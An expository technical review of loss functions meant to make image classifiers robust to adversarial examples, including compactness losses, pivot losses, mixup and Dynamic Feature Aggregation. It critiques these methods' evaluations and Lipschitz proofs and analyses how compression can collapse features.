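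They also calculate how a perturbation affects a single linear unit with n inputs. Its effect on the output can grow in proportion to n without rescaling, but only in proportion to √n with it. However, rescaling divides the clean signal by the same factor, so the perturbation's size relative to the signal doesn't change.

Compact convolution extends the idea to every layer. A convolutional layer multiplies each small patch of its input by the same weights, and the compact version first normalises the patch:

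output = w · ( α · patch / (‖patch‖ + 0.01) ) + b

The scale α adds one learned number per layer, and training needs no additional passes through the network. On CIFAR-10, under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, an ordinary 11-layer network kept 14.30% accuracy. Rescaling only the last embedding raised this to 63.71%, and using compact convolution throughout the network raised it to 69.65%.

FGSM takes a single step, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness. Other results in the same paper are strong evidence of gradient masking, because the attack worked better with an ordinary network's gradients than with the compact network's own. FGSM images computed on the ordinary network cut the compact network's accuracy to 41.33%, while those computed on the compact network itself left it at 69.65%.

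The paper's two attacks that look for the smallest successful change also give conflicting results. DeepFool needed a change 39 times as large, relative to the image, to fool the compact network as to fool the ordinary one. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the compact network on 99.95% of images with an average Euclidean change of 0.352, compared with 0.277 for the ordinary network. So small adversarial changes existed for almost every image, and DeepFool had failed to find them. The simpler method of rescaling only the last embedding did better against the Carlini-Wagner attack, raising the average change to 0.717, although the attack then failed on nearly 6% of images.

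### Compactness in probability

Images of one class may vary too much for their embeddings to gather around a single point. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, raise this objection to geometric losses and work with the output probabilities instead. They start from an observation about where attacks land. As they increased the budget on CIFAR-10, most of the newly fooled images went to the class that the network had ranked second for the clean image. The true class therefore needs a large lead over its closest rivals, and for each image the loss is

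Σ_{j≠y} max(0, p_j + ξ − p_y), with ξ = 0.995

This loss is zero once the true class's probability exceeds every other class's by at least 0.995. The comparison with the wrong classes keeps the classes apart, since a network that gave all images the same probabilities could not meet this margin for every class. The loss compresses the set of outputs, so two embeddings of one class can both have zero loss and still lie far from each other, as with cross-entropy.

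Since a network can reach such a lead by scaling up its logits, Li and colleagues add a logit constraint, 0.05 · max(0, s_y − s_j), where j is the most probable wrong class. The two terms conflict, because a lead of 0.995 in probability requires a logit gap of at least log 399, or about 6, and the constraint penalises the whole gap.

Their justification for the constraint comes close to supplying the missing Lipschitz premise. They want the gap s_y − s_j to change slowly as the image changes, and they bound its rate of change by the size of the gap divided by the size of the perturbation. But this bound assumes that the perturbation does not close the gap, which means that the network is already robust. If it is not, shrinking the gap may bring the decision boundary closer without reducing the rate of change.

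Training on CIFAR-10 used cross-entropy for 150 epochs and the new loss for another 150. A 13-layer network (VGG-13) trained this way had 27.6% accuracy under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.04, up from 0.0%, while its clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.6% to 91.2%. The gain depended heavily on the architecture, and a ResNet-56 had only 10.2% accuracy under the same attack.

Li and colleagues rule out gradient masking with the same three arguments as Mustafa and colleagues, but their measurements do not support those arguments well. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no budget, so it should eventually fool the network on every image, yet VGG-13 still classified 30.2% correctly. The search was limited to 100 steps and evidently stopped too early. Under a variant of PGD that carries momentum from step to step, accuracy was 34.3% at a budget of 0.04 and still 32.4% at 0.2, which lets the attacker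 change every pixel value by up to 51 brightness levels.

The CIFAR-100 results are worse for the paper's case. With a perturbation budget of 0.015, the network's accuracy was 52.6% under white-box PGD but 22.1% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients using only the network's outputs on nearby images.

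## Losses that pull features toward pivot points

A class centre represents thousands of images, and a loss that pulls embeddings toward it usually acts only on images in the training set. A pivot is an embedding that the network computes from particular inputs during training. These inputs can be new, such as an attacked copy of an image or a blend of two images, so a pivot loss can affect how the embedding changes when the image changes.

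### The clean image as the pivot

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, start from adversarial training and add a pull between embeddings. Each batch of 128 contains 64 training images and a perturbed copy x' of each. To make the copies, they take one gradient step toward the class with the lowest probability. The network trains on the whole batch with cross-entropy, plus a pivot loss for each pair:

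pivot loss = ‖f(x') − f(x)‖², with f(x) held constant

Na and colleagues treat the clean embedding f(x) as the correct answer, so they hold it constant. No gradient flows through it, and the loss only moves the perturbed embedding toward it. The loss contains no labels, so it is just as low when the network puts both images in the same wrong class, and only the cross-entropy penalises that mistake.

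The pivot loss penalises the encoder for turning a perturbation of a given size into a large change in the features. The margin argument for centre losses leaves out this stretching. However, the pivot loss penalises it only for the perturbations used in training, and a one-step attack produces weak ones.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, one-step adversarial training alone gave 60.2% accuracy under an iterated version of FGSM, and adding the pivot loss raised this to 88.9%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. The table gives accuracies in per cent for a 110-layer network. The Carlini-Wagner figures come from only 100 images.

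| Training | Clean | FGSM, 16/255 | Iterated FGSM, 4/255 | Carlini-Wagner, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial | 92.3 | 95.2 | 9.2 | 4 |
| With pivot loss | 92.3 | 91.6 | 20.9 | 7 |
| With cascade images | 92.3 | 66.7 | 33.4 | 5 |
| With both | 91.5 | 69.1 | 42.5 | 15 |

The cascade images come from an iterated attack on another network, which Na and colleagues had already trained with the pivot loss. Adding them to the training set lets the network learn from some stronger perturbations without the extra computation of running an iterated attack at every step.

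The first row shows the weakness of one-step training. The network classifies FGSM images with a budget of 16/255 more accurately than clean ones, yet an attack of five small steps with a quarter of that budget cuts its accuracy to 9.2%. It has learned to make one-step attacks fail but remains vulnerable to others. The pivot loss more than doubles accuracy under the iterated attack, but raises it by only three percentage points under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

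The best variant that Na and colleagues tested was 16% accurate under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Athalye and colleagues could not lower that figure, and they credit Na and colleagues with running a strong attack themselves. But they point out that PGD adversarial training keeps accuracy over 70% at about the same perturbation budget. Giving the pivot loss more weight raises accuracy under iterated attacks, but it lowers accuracy on clean inputs and eventually makes the classes overlap.

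Na and colleagues also tried letting both embeddings move toward each other. On MNIST this gave 88.5%, almost the same as the one-way pull. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) gives a reason to prefer the one-way version. It splits the two-way pull into a part that moves the perturbed embedding toward the clean one and a part that moves the clean embedding toward the possibly corrupted one. With the two-way pull, the gradients of the distance loss and the classification loss conflicted. Stopping the gradient through the clean embedding fixed this.

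### Mixup and manifold mixup

A pivot can also come from two clean images, without any attack during training. The technique behind this is mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced as a general way to improve classifiers. It draws two training images at random, along with a mixing proportion λ between 0 and 1, and blends both the pixels and the labels:

x̂ = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j

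ŷ = λ y_i + (1 − λ) y_j

Here y_i is a vector with a 1 for the image's class and 0 for all others. A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck has a label with 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for truck, and the network trains on it with cross-entropy. The proportion λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which makes every proportion equally likely when α = 1. This training is meant to make the network's output change steadily as one image fades into another. Mixup adds almost no computation and improves clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it cut the error of a wide residual network from 3.8% to 2.7%.

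Mixup helps little against a strong attack. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with a 101-layer network, letting the attacker change each pixel value by up to 4 brightness levels. Mixup raised accuracy from 9.3% to 24.8% under single-step FGSM, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% under ten-step FGSM.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, offer an explanation. They expand the mixup loss around the training images and keep terms up to second order. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, they prove that this approximation is at least as large as the matching approximation of the loss under an ℓ2 attack, provided that the classifier gets every training image right. A low mixup loss then implies a low loss under attack. With α = 1, the attack radius for which this holds works out at

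radius = ⅓ · R · (length of the shortest training image)

where R is the smallest absolute cosine between the classifier's weight vector and any training image. A single image nearly at right angles to the weight vector makes R, and so the radius, almost zero. Zhang, Deng and colleagues extend the result to a class of neural networks, but they conclude only that mixup can protect against small attacks, which they associate with single-step methods.

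*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) applies the same blending inside the network. For each batch, the method picks a layer at random, runs the images up to that layer, blends the resulting vectors in pairs, and runs the blends through the remaining layers. The loss is again the cross-entropy on the mixed labels, and its gradients update the layers both before and after the blend.

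Training on blended embeddings with blended labels can compress classes without an explicit distance penalty. Suppose an even blend of a cat and a truck lands on the same point as a blend of another cat and truck that is 95% truck. The two blends have different labels, so the network cannot fit both. It can remove such conflicts by rearranging the embeddings so that all blends landing on the same point have the same label. Verma and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network can reach the minimum of this loss if the layer has at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes. With exactly K − 1 dimensions, each class shrinks to a single point while the classes stay apart, which is within-class collapse.

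Real embeddings usually have more dimensions than that, and the theorem then allows much more spread. For ten classes and embeddings of 64 numbers, each class can still vary freely in 55 directions, because a linear head can ignore those directions. Verma and colleagues still measured some flattening. In small networks trained on MNIST, they summed all but the largest singular value of each class's hidden vectors to measure how far the vectors spread beyond their main direction. Manifold mixup reduced this total from 78.67 to 40.98, while blending only the images reduced it to 66.89.

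On CIFAR-10, manifold mixup raised accuracy under FGSM from 36.3% to 77.5%. Verma and colleagues quote 56.1% for a network with PGD adversarial training, so anyone who tested only with FGSM would wrongly conclude that manifold mixup was the better defence. Against PGD, they found that manifold mixup gave no significant improvement. They had expected this, because blending covers only the directions from one training image toward another.

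### Dynamic Feature Aggregation

Liu and colleagues, who wanted to leave no room for attacks in embedding space, add an explicit distance penalty to these two techniques. In their method, Dynamic Feature Aggregation, the embedding of a mixed image serves as the pivot. The head is fixed before training, with weight vectors at right angles to one another, and each logit is the cosine of the angle between the embedding and a weight vector. Each training step then runs as follows:

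1. Draw two training images x_i and x_j, whatever their classes, and a mixing proportion λ.
2. Blend them into x̂ = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j.
3. Compute the three embeddings z_i = f(x_i), z_j = f(x_j) and ẑ = f(x̂).
4. Compute the aggregation loss, ‖λ z_i + (1 − λ) z_j − ẑ + n‖², where n is random Gaussian noise.
5. Compute the cross-entropy on the mixed label twice, once for ẑ and once for λ z_i + (1 − λ) z_j.
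6. Add the losses with equal weight and update the encoder.

The first cross-entropy in step 5 is ordinary mixup, and the second is manifold mixup at the last embedding. The method adds step 4, which compares the embedding of the blended input with the blend of the two original inputs' embeddings. Unlike the pivot loss of Na and colleagues, this step does not stop any gradient, so all three embeddings can move.

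Liu and colleagues add the noise to prevent overfitting. With a squared distance, however, zero-mean noise only adds a constant to the expected loss, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged. They describe the distance as a mean squared error, but their printed formula takes a square root, for which this would not hold exactly. In their tests, average accuracy under attack stayed between 52.5% and 56.9% as the noise level varied from 0.001 to 0.1.

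### When the aggregation loss is zero

Leaving the noise aside, the aggregation loss for a pair of images is zero when

f(λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j) = λ f(x_i) + (1 − λ) f(x_j)

In other words, as one image fades steadily into the other, the embedding moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Every affine encoder, f(x) = Ax + b with a matrix A and a vector b, satisfies this for every pair:

A(λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j) + b = λ(A x_i + b) + (1 − λ)(A x_j + b)

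The matrix A can be arbitrarily large, so an affine encoder that places cats and trucks a million units apart has zero loss. The special case A = 0 also has zero loss. In this trivial collapse, every image gets the same embedding. Liu and colleagues warn about it and use the orthogonal head to rule it out.

The aggregation loss therefore measures how far the encoder departs from a straight line, which is a different matter from how compact its embeddings are or how sensitive it is. Two encoders that take a single number as input make the difference plain:

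- f(x) = 1000x has zero loss, but its Lipschitz constant is 1000.
- f(x) = |x| never stretches a distance, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its loss is not zero. Halfway between −1 and 1 the encoder gives 0, while the average of the two embeddings is 1.

The loss pulls the blend of z_i and z_j toward the pivot ẑ, but it does not necessarily pull the two embeddings toward each other. It penalises ‖u‖², where u = λ z_i + (1 − λ) z_j − ẑ. The gradient is 2λu with respect to z_i and 2(1 − λ)u with respect to z_j. For an even blend these are equal, so if the embeddings could move freely, a training step would shift both by the same amount in the same direction and leave the distance between them unchanged. A loss that penalised ‖z_i − ẑ‖² and ‖z_j − ẑ‖² separately would pull them together, and it would mostly pull different classes together, since two random CIFAR-10 images belong to different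 classes nine times out of ten.

Compression can still come from other parts of the method. Halving every embedding cuts the squared aggregation loss to a quarter without changing any prediction, and manifold mixup can also flatten the classes. Liu and colleagues measured tighter clusters than in an ordinary network, but the aggregation loss may not have caused the tightening.

Training cannot make the encoder fully affine, because the whole classifier would then be linear in the pixels, and linear classifiers are poor at recognising photographs. The cross-entropy keeps the encoder curved, while the aggregation loss straightens it between training images. This straightening could help a little against adversarial examples. Among all paths from z_i to z_j, a straight line at constant speed has the smallest maximum stretch, so for given end points the loss limits the encoder's sensitivity along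 the line between the two images. It does not limit how far apart the end points are, or what the encoder does in other directions.

### The Lipschitz theorem

Liu and colleagues make the much stronger claim, stated as a theorem, that Dynamic Feature Aggregation is "a precise and universal solution" for any Lipschitz constant, so that minimising the aggregation loss ensures Lipschitz continuity. The two one-number encoders above are counterexamples, so the proof must contain an error.

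One fault is in its hypothesis. The proof assumes that the distance d between images is a "linear metric", meaning that for any four images

d(x_1, x_2) + d(x_3, x_4) = d(x_1, x_4) + d(x_2, x_3)

Let x_1 and x_2 both be an image a, and let x_3 and x_4 both be an image b. The left side becomes d(a, a) + d(b, b), which is zero, since any image is at distance zero from itself. The right side becomes 2 · d(a, b). So d(a, b) = 0 for every pair of images, including a cat and a truck. No useful distance satisfies the hypothesis. If one applied it anyway, the Lipschitz condition would require all embeddings to be at distance zero from one another, which is the trivial collapse that the orthogonal head is meant to prevent.

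The proof also has the implication backwards. It derives a zero aggregation loss from the assumption that the encoder is Lipschitz, then concludes that a zero loss makes the encoder Lipschitz. A defence needs the second statement, which does not follow from the first. Liu and colleagues use the theorem to argue that their method is superior in principle to mixup, so that argument fails too, and only the experiments can show whether the method works.

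### Accuracy under attack

Liu and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with each method. The table gives accuracies in per cent. PGD-8 and PGD-16 take 8 and 16 steps of 2/255 each. CW is the Carlini-Wagner attack with 100 steps, and c is the weight of its penalty on the logits.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD-8, 4/255 | PGD-16, 4/255 | CW, c = 0.01 | CW, c = 0.05 | Average under attack |
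|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.28 | 38.03 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 11.10 | 0.39 | 10.14 |
| Mixup | 97.01 | 60.17 | 3.97 | 1.16 | 30.32 | 2.36 | 19.60 |
| Manifold mixup | 97.12 | 59.32 | 7.97 | 2.97 | 51.47 | 11.12 | 26.57 |
| Dynamic Feature Aggregation | 96.80 | 74.18 | 32.12 | 22.12 | 81.39 | 74.72 | 56.91 |
| Adversarial training | 92.18 | 48.99 | 66.77 | 66.42 | 87.14 | 67.18 | 67.30 |

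Dynamic Feature Aggregation averages 56.9% across weak and stronger attacks, compared with 19.6% for mixup and 67.3% for adversarial training. It beats adversarial training by 25 points under FGSM but trails it by 44 points under PGD-16, which has half FGSM's budget.

Doubling the number of PGD steps also cuts the method's accuracy by ten points, from 32.1% to 22.1%, while the adversarially trained network loses only a third of a point. Under the test that Carlini and colleagues recommend, the ten-point drop means that the attack had not converged, so 22.1% is an overestimate of the method's robustness. Liu and colleagues did not report PGD with more than 16 steps or with the usual budget of 8/255, and they did not run AutoAttack or an adaptive attack.

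The two Carlini-Wagner columns probably overstate the method's robustness even more. This attack minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus c times the lead of the true class's logit. The logits here are cosines between one embedding and ten orthogonal vectors, so the true class can lead by at most √(10/9), or about 1.05. Removing this lead lowers the objective by at most 0.0105 when c is 0.01 and 0.053 when c is 0.05. Perturbations longer than about 0.10 and 0.23, respectively, therefore raise the objective overall. Spread over the whole image, these lengths change each pixel value by roughly half a brightness step and one brightness step.

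The same attack has reason to make changes about three times as long against an ordinary network whose true class leads by 10. So if the attack used the cosines as the formulas define them, it was much weaker against Dynamic Feature Aggregation than against the networks in the first three rows. Liu and colleagues' ablation is consistent with this. Adding only the orthogonal head to mixup raised accuracy from 2.4% to 49.5% at c = 0.05, but only from 1.2% to 2.7% under PGD-16.

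Liu and colleagues call adversarial training slow and present their method as an alternative, but the adversarial training in the table is the fast method of Shafahi and colleagues. Dynamic Feature Aggregation has to encode the mixed images as well as the originals, so it is unlikely to be faster than that method. Its clear advantage is clean accuracy, which is 4.6 points higher.

The pattern is similar on other datasets, but accuracies are lower. On CIFAR-100, the method averages 21.6% accuracy under the five attacks, compared with 6.6% for mixup and 41.4% for adversarial training. Its accuracy under PGD-16 is 7.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the method averages 17.4%, compared with 10.1% for mixup and 28.7% for adversarial training, and its accuracy under PGD-16 is 5.0%.

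Liu and colleagues also used their loss to improve a detector of out-of-distribution images, which belong to none of the training classes. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and pictures of scenes as the out-of-distribution images, the F1 score, a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.907 to 0.937. This may be useful, but it has little bearing on robustness, because nobody had altered the pictures of scenes to fool the network.

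A related defence lost nearly all of its apparent gain in an independent test, which is a reason for caution. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a method that blends images at prediction time instead of during training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method had appeared to raise the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 42.5% to about 57%, even under an attack that its designers had adapted to it. Accuracy fell to 43.9% when the evaluators ran 50 PGD steps through the complete blending procedure.

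### AdaptiveMix

*Improving GAN Training via Feature Space Shrinkage* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which shares five authors with the earlier *Dynamic Feature Aggregation*, renames that paper's loss AdaptiveMix and applies it to generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator separates the two kinds too sharply, the generator gets little useful guidance. AdaptiveMix blends real and generated images to make the discriminator's response smoother.

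The loss seems to work well for this purpose. On 5,000 photographs of faces, it improved a standard GAN's FID score, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, from 36.05 to 18.77.

The explanation of why the method works has changed slightly. Mixed images are now treated as "hard samples" near the edge of a class in embedding space, and pulling them toward the original "easy" images is supposed to shrink the class. This explanation fits only blends of two images from the same class. The paper also tests robust classification, but the method's accuracies under attack are identical to those in the 2022 paper, so they add no new evidence.

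The theorem is also weaker than before. AdaptiveMix is now an "approximate" solution for Lipschitz continuity, and the distance between images is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. This removes the impossible linear metric, but the new proof needs another quantity to be zero:

B = ‖x̂ − λ x_i‖₁ + ‖x̂ − (1 − λ) x_j‖₁

Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that B averages out to zero over a batch because x_i and x_j have the same mean. But x̂ − λ x_i is simply (1 − λ) x_j, and x̂ − (1 − λ) x_j is λ x_i, so

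B = (1 − λ) ‖x_j‖₁ + λ ‖x_i‖₁

This is a weighted average of the sizes of the two images. Because sizes cannot be negative, they cannot cancel out, so B is zero only if every contributing pixel value is zero.

In the 2023 paper, Liu, Zhang and colleagues took pairs of images and divided the distance between the discriminator's embeddings by the distance between the images. On real photographs, AdaptiveMix lowered the average ratio from 3.17 to 1.39. The researchers take this as a guarantee of Lipschitz continuity, but the Lipschitz constant depends on the largest ratio, which a low average does not limit. The average also falls when all the embeddings shrink together.

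## How compression can collapse the features

A compactness loss measures distances between embeddings, and these can fall in three ways that leave very different classifiers behind. Papers use "collapse" or "trivial solution" for more than one of them. The class radius r and the smallest distance between two centres, D, tell them apart:

- In trivial collapse, inputs of all classes receive the same embedding. Both r and D are zero, and no head can recover the class.
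- In shrinkage, all embeddings scale toward zero together. Both r and D fall by the same factor, so r/D stays the same, and the network is as accurate and as vulnerable as before.
- In within-class collapse, r falls to zero while D does not. Compactness losses aim for this outcome.

### Centre loss on its own

Centre loss is zero whenever every embedding sits on its own class's centre, wherever the centres are. The loss is therefore zero even if all the classes share the same centre. Wen and colleagues report that with centre loss alone, the embeddings and centres degrade to zeros.

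This is not obvious from the loss itself. If each centre is the mean of its class, the pulls on the embeddings of that class cancel out, so embeddings that could move freely would gather at ten separate means. But embeddings cannot move freely, because one set of weights produces them all. Suppose the encoder's last layer computes z = A h + b from the activations h of the layer before. The gradient of the centre loss with respect to A is then

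A · S, where S = Σ_i (h_i − h̄_{y_i})(h_i − h̄_{y_i})ᵀ

and h̄_k is the mean of h in class k. The matrix S describes how much h varies within classes. Each training step shrinks A in every direction in which images of the same class differ, including directions that also separate the classes. Unless some direction has no within-class variation at all, A decays to zero. The gradient with respect to b is zero, so every embedding ends up at b, which usually starts at zero.

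Anomaly detectors face the same problem, with no second class to prevent it. Deep SVDD, by Ruff and colleagues, trains on normal images only and pulls all their embeddings toward one centre, so that unusual images should land farther away. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) describes its degenerate solution, "hypersphere collapse", in which all inputs map to a single point. According to the survey *One-Class Classification* (2021), Ruff and colleagues found that either a learnable centre or bias terms in the network lead to a trivial solution. Training can move a learnable centre to wherever a constant encoder maps its inputs, and it can set the weights of a layer with bias terms to zero so that the layer outputs the centre exactly. Deep SVDD therefore fixes the centre and omits the bias terms, which limits what the network can represent.

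### What cross-entropy adds

Classifiers have labels, and cross-entropy makes trivial collapse expensive. If all images have the same embedding, the head gives them all the same probabilities. With K equally common classes, the best it can do is p_k = 1/K for each, so the average cross-entropy is at least

log K

A collapsed network has a loss of log K, where K is the number of classes, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred. A strong enough penalty can raise the total loss of a network that separates the classes above log K, and the collapsed network then has the lower loss.

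Wen and colleagues were far from this point. If each of their 17,189 people has the same number of photographs, log K is about 9.75, and at their weight of λ = 0.003 collapse would beat a perfect classifier only if the root-mean-square distance between the embeddings and their centres exceeded about 80 units. When they varied λ from 0 to 0.1, face verification accuracy stayed largely stable over a wide range.

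The head used in Dynamic Feature Aggregation reduces the classification penalty for collapse. Its logits are cosines, so even a perfect embedding cannot bring the cross-entropy for ten classes below about 1.42 if the softmax uses the cosines unscaled, as in the printed formula. The loss under collapse is then only 0.88 higher than that of the best possible classifier, and the gap is smaller on mixed labels. Liu and colleagues never trained the aggregation loss with an ordinary head, so they did not demonstrate the collapse that their orthogonal head is meant to prevent.

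### A two-class example

The balance between compression and cross-entropy is easiest to see when embeddings are single numbers. Put the centres of two classes at +a and −a, and let the embeddings lie 0.5a from their centre on average. For example, half of the first class could be at 0.5a and half at 1.5a. The head weight is 1, so an embedding z has logits z and −z, and an embedding at its centre leads by 2a. Using the cross-entropy at the centre and a penalty of λ times the average distance gives

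loss = log(1 + e^(−2a)) + 0.5λa

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best a for λ below 2:

a = ½ log(4/λ − 1)

When λ is 2 or more, the best a is exactly zero. Near a = 0, moving the classes apart lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 1 and raises the penalty at a rate of 0.5λ, so once λ reaches 2, separating them no longer lowers the total loss. Averaging the cross-entropy over the actual embeddings instead of using the centre would change the best a slightly, but the threshold would still be 2.

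With a squared penalty, the second term becomes 0.25λa². Its slope at a = 0 is zero, so moving the classes slightly apart always lowers the loss. The best value of a shrinks roughly as 2/λ for large λ but never reaches zero.

| λ | Best a, distance penalty | Best a, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.02 |

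Accuracy does not drop until the collapse in the middle column is complete, because every embedding is on the correct side of zero as long as a is positive. It is still 100% at λ = 1.99, where a is 0.005, but falls to 50% at λ = 2.

The example assumes that the spread shrinks in proportion to a. In a real network it may not, because some images of different classes look alike and are hard for the encoder to separate. If the spread stops shrinking while a continues to fall, the classes overlap, even under a squared penalty.

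### When the head can grow

So far the head weight has been fixed at 1. If training can change it to w, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−2wa)) + 0.5λa

The cross-entropy now depends only on the product wa. In the solution for λ = 1, a is 0.55, the cross-entropy is 0.288 and the penalty is 0.275. Dividing a by 100 and multiplying w by 100 leaves the cross-entropy at 0.288 and cuts the penalty to 0.003. The network still makes the same predictions on every image, clean or attacked, so the lower loss doesn't make it more robust. Unless something limits w, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), a can keep shrinking toward zero.

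A head that can grow also makes trivial collapse avoidable in principle, since the threshold rises from λ = 2 to λ = 2w. But while w is below λ/2, the penalty pulls a toward zero. If a reaches zero before w has grown enough, the cross-entropy no longer depends on w, so the head receives no gradient and cannot recover. A strong penalty is therefore most dangerous at the start of training, when the head has not yet learned anything. Mustafa and colleagues' two-stage training avoids this by starting with cross-entropy alone.

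### Shrinkage in trained networks

*Generative One-Shot Face Recognition* (2019) reports that training too long with centre loss produced features with very small norms and worse performance than training without it. Shrinkage alone would not have changed the predictions, so the penalty must have done other damage as well. The paper's alternative loss penalises only the angle between an embedding and its class's weight vector, so it does not directly affect the embedding's length.

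Na and colleagues trained a network with two-dimensional embeddings on MNIST and plotted them. Their pivot loss brought clean and attacked embeddings closer together and tightened the classes, but it also shortened the embeddings. On CIFAR-10, with a 20-layer network, training diverged when the weight of the pivot loss exceeded 0.3. The printed formula sums the squared distances of all the pairs in a batch but averages the cross-entropy, so with 64 pairs, a weight of 0.3 on the sum equals a weight of about 19 on the average squared distance.

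Na and colleagues say the divergence occurs because shorter embeddings eventually make the classes overlap. Shortening alone cannot cause overlap, because it reduces the gaps between classes and the spread within them by the same factor. If the classes did overlap, the spread must have shrunk more slowly than the gaps. Alternatively, the large weight may have made the training steps unstable. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

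### Compactness alone or separation alone

Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024) prove in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection* that any ordinary classifier can shrink in this way. Their Proposition 5.3 concerns a network whose embedding comes from a convolutional or fully connected layer, with or without a ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero. Multiplying that layer's weights, its constants, and the constants b_k of the head by any α > 0 makes every embedding α times as long and every logit α times as large. The ranking of the logits does not change, so the predicted class stays the same.

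Two measures of the features do change, both by the factor α:

- The dispersion of a class is the largest distance between the embeddings of two of its training images.
- The margin of a class is the smallest distance from any of its training embeddings to a decision boundary.

Scaling the features by α = 0.1 makes the classes ten times tighter, which lowers a loss that rewards only compactness. Scaling them by α = 10 makes the margins ten times wider, which lowers a loss that rewards only separation. Neither change alters the predicted classes. The "trivial solutions" of Nguyen and colleagues are therefore rescalings, and the proposition does not show that a network will map all classes to one point. Its wording is also slightly too strong, because it says that the network's output stays the same, while the proof covers only the predicted class. The probabilities do change when the logits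 grow or shrink, so cross-entropy discourages this shrinkage unless the head's weights grow to compensate.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that making classes more compact during training does not automatically separate them, because the points move and the total variance can change. If the points were fixed, the total variance would be fixed too. Since that total is the sum of the variance within classes and the variance between them, a grouping that minimised one would maximise the other.

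Their solution is to require both compactness and separation on the same scale. The compactness term is zero once an embedding is within δ_v of its class centre, and the separation term is zero once the centre is at least δ_d from every boundary. If both terms are zero and δ_d is more than twice δ_v, any two training embeddings of the same class are closer together than any two from different classes. Rescaling alone cannot achieve this, because it leaves the ratio of spread to separation unchanged. But neither condition limits how sensitive the encoder is to changes in its input.

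### Repulsion without a limit

The prototype conformity loss of Mustafa and colleagues has the opposite problem. By the triangle inequality, its attraction term is never larger than the sum of its two repulsion terms. The loss is therefore never positive, and trivial collapse gives it its highest possible value, zero.

It has no best value. If every embedding sits on its centre and all the centres are a distance D apart, the attraction term is zero and each repulsion term is D, so the loss is

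0 − (D + D) = −2D

Doubling D doubles this negative number, so the loss falls without limit as the centres move apart. At D = 15 it is −30, whereas the cross-entropy of a perfect ten-class classifier is only 2.30 lower than that of a collapsed one. The squared version in the later paper gives −2D², which pushes the centres apart more strongly the farther apart they are.

Adding cross-entropy does not restore a minimum, since cross-entropy is never negative and tends to fall as the embeddings grow longer. But it pushes them outward much more weakly. In the two-class example without a penalty, a must rise from 2.3 to 4.6 to reduce the cross-entropy from 0.01 to 0.0001, and by another 2.3 for each further hundredfold reduction. Pang and colleagues find similar logarithmic growth for their family of softmax losses and note that batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network,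 keeps embeddings from growing to infinity in practice. Weight decay can also limit their growth. These limits come from the rest of the training setup, so changing the architecture or optimiser can alter the final scale of the features.

Unbounded repulsion lets training keep lowering the loss by enlarging the whole embedding, without changing r/D or the robustness. This is less harmful than trivial collapse, which destroys the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues guard against this growth with the threshold δ_d and an optional penalty on the length of the class centres.

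### Within-class collapse on purpose

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2023), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, compress the features far more strongly than the other methods and still keep the classes apart. They use no class centres. They insert a linear layer before the head, take its output z as the embedding, and penalise its squared length:

loss = cross-entropy + γ‖z‖²

The penalty pulls every image toward the same point, the origin, which looks like a recipe for trivial collapse. As in the two-class example, the squared penalty prevents this. Its gradient, 2γz, vanishes at the origin, while cross-entropy still pushes an embedding of class y in the direction of w_y minus the average weight vector. The two balance where

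2γz = w_y − Σ_k p_k w_k

For a fixed head, this equation has exactly one solution for each class. Cross-entropy is convex in z, meaning it curves upward or is flat in every direction. Adding γ‖z‖² makes it curve upward in all of them, so the loss has only one minimum. Because the loss depends on the image only through z and the label, all images of a class have the same best embedding. Classes with different weight vectors have different best embeddings.

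Sbailò and Ghiringhelli give a longer derivation for large γ, assuming that the network already classifies every training image correctly. The argument above holds for any γ > 0, provided the encoder can place each embedding freely. In practice, a weak penalty may take far too long to bring the embeddings together, which is a reason to use a strong one.

In their experiments, γ starts at 0.01 and grows by 5% per epoch until it reaches one million, after about 378 of the 800 epochs. The network therefore learns to separate the classes before the penalty becomes severe, and the head can grow along with it. On CIFAR-10, they compared an 18-layer residual network trained this way with the same network trained without the penalty:

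| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class covariance | 0.080 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Separation ratio | 3.12 | 298.6 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 94.54 | 94.98 |

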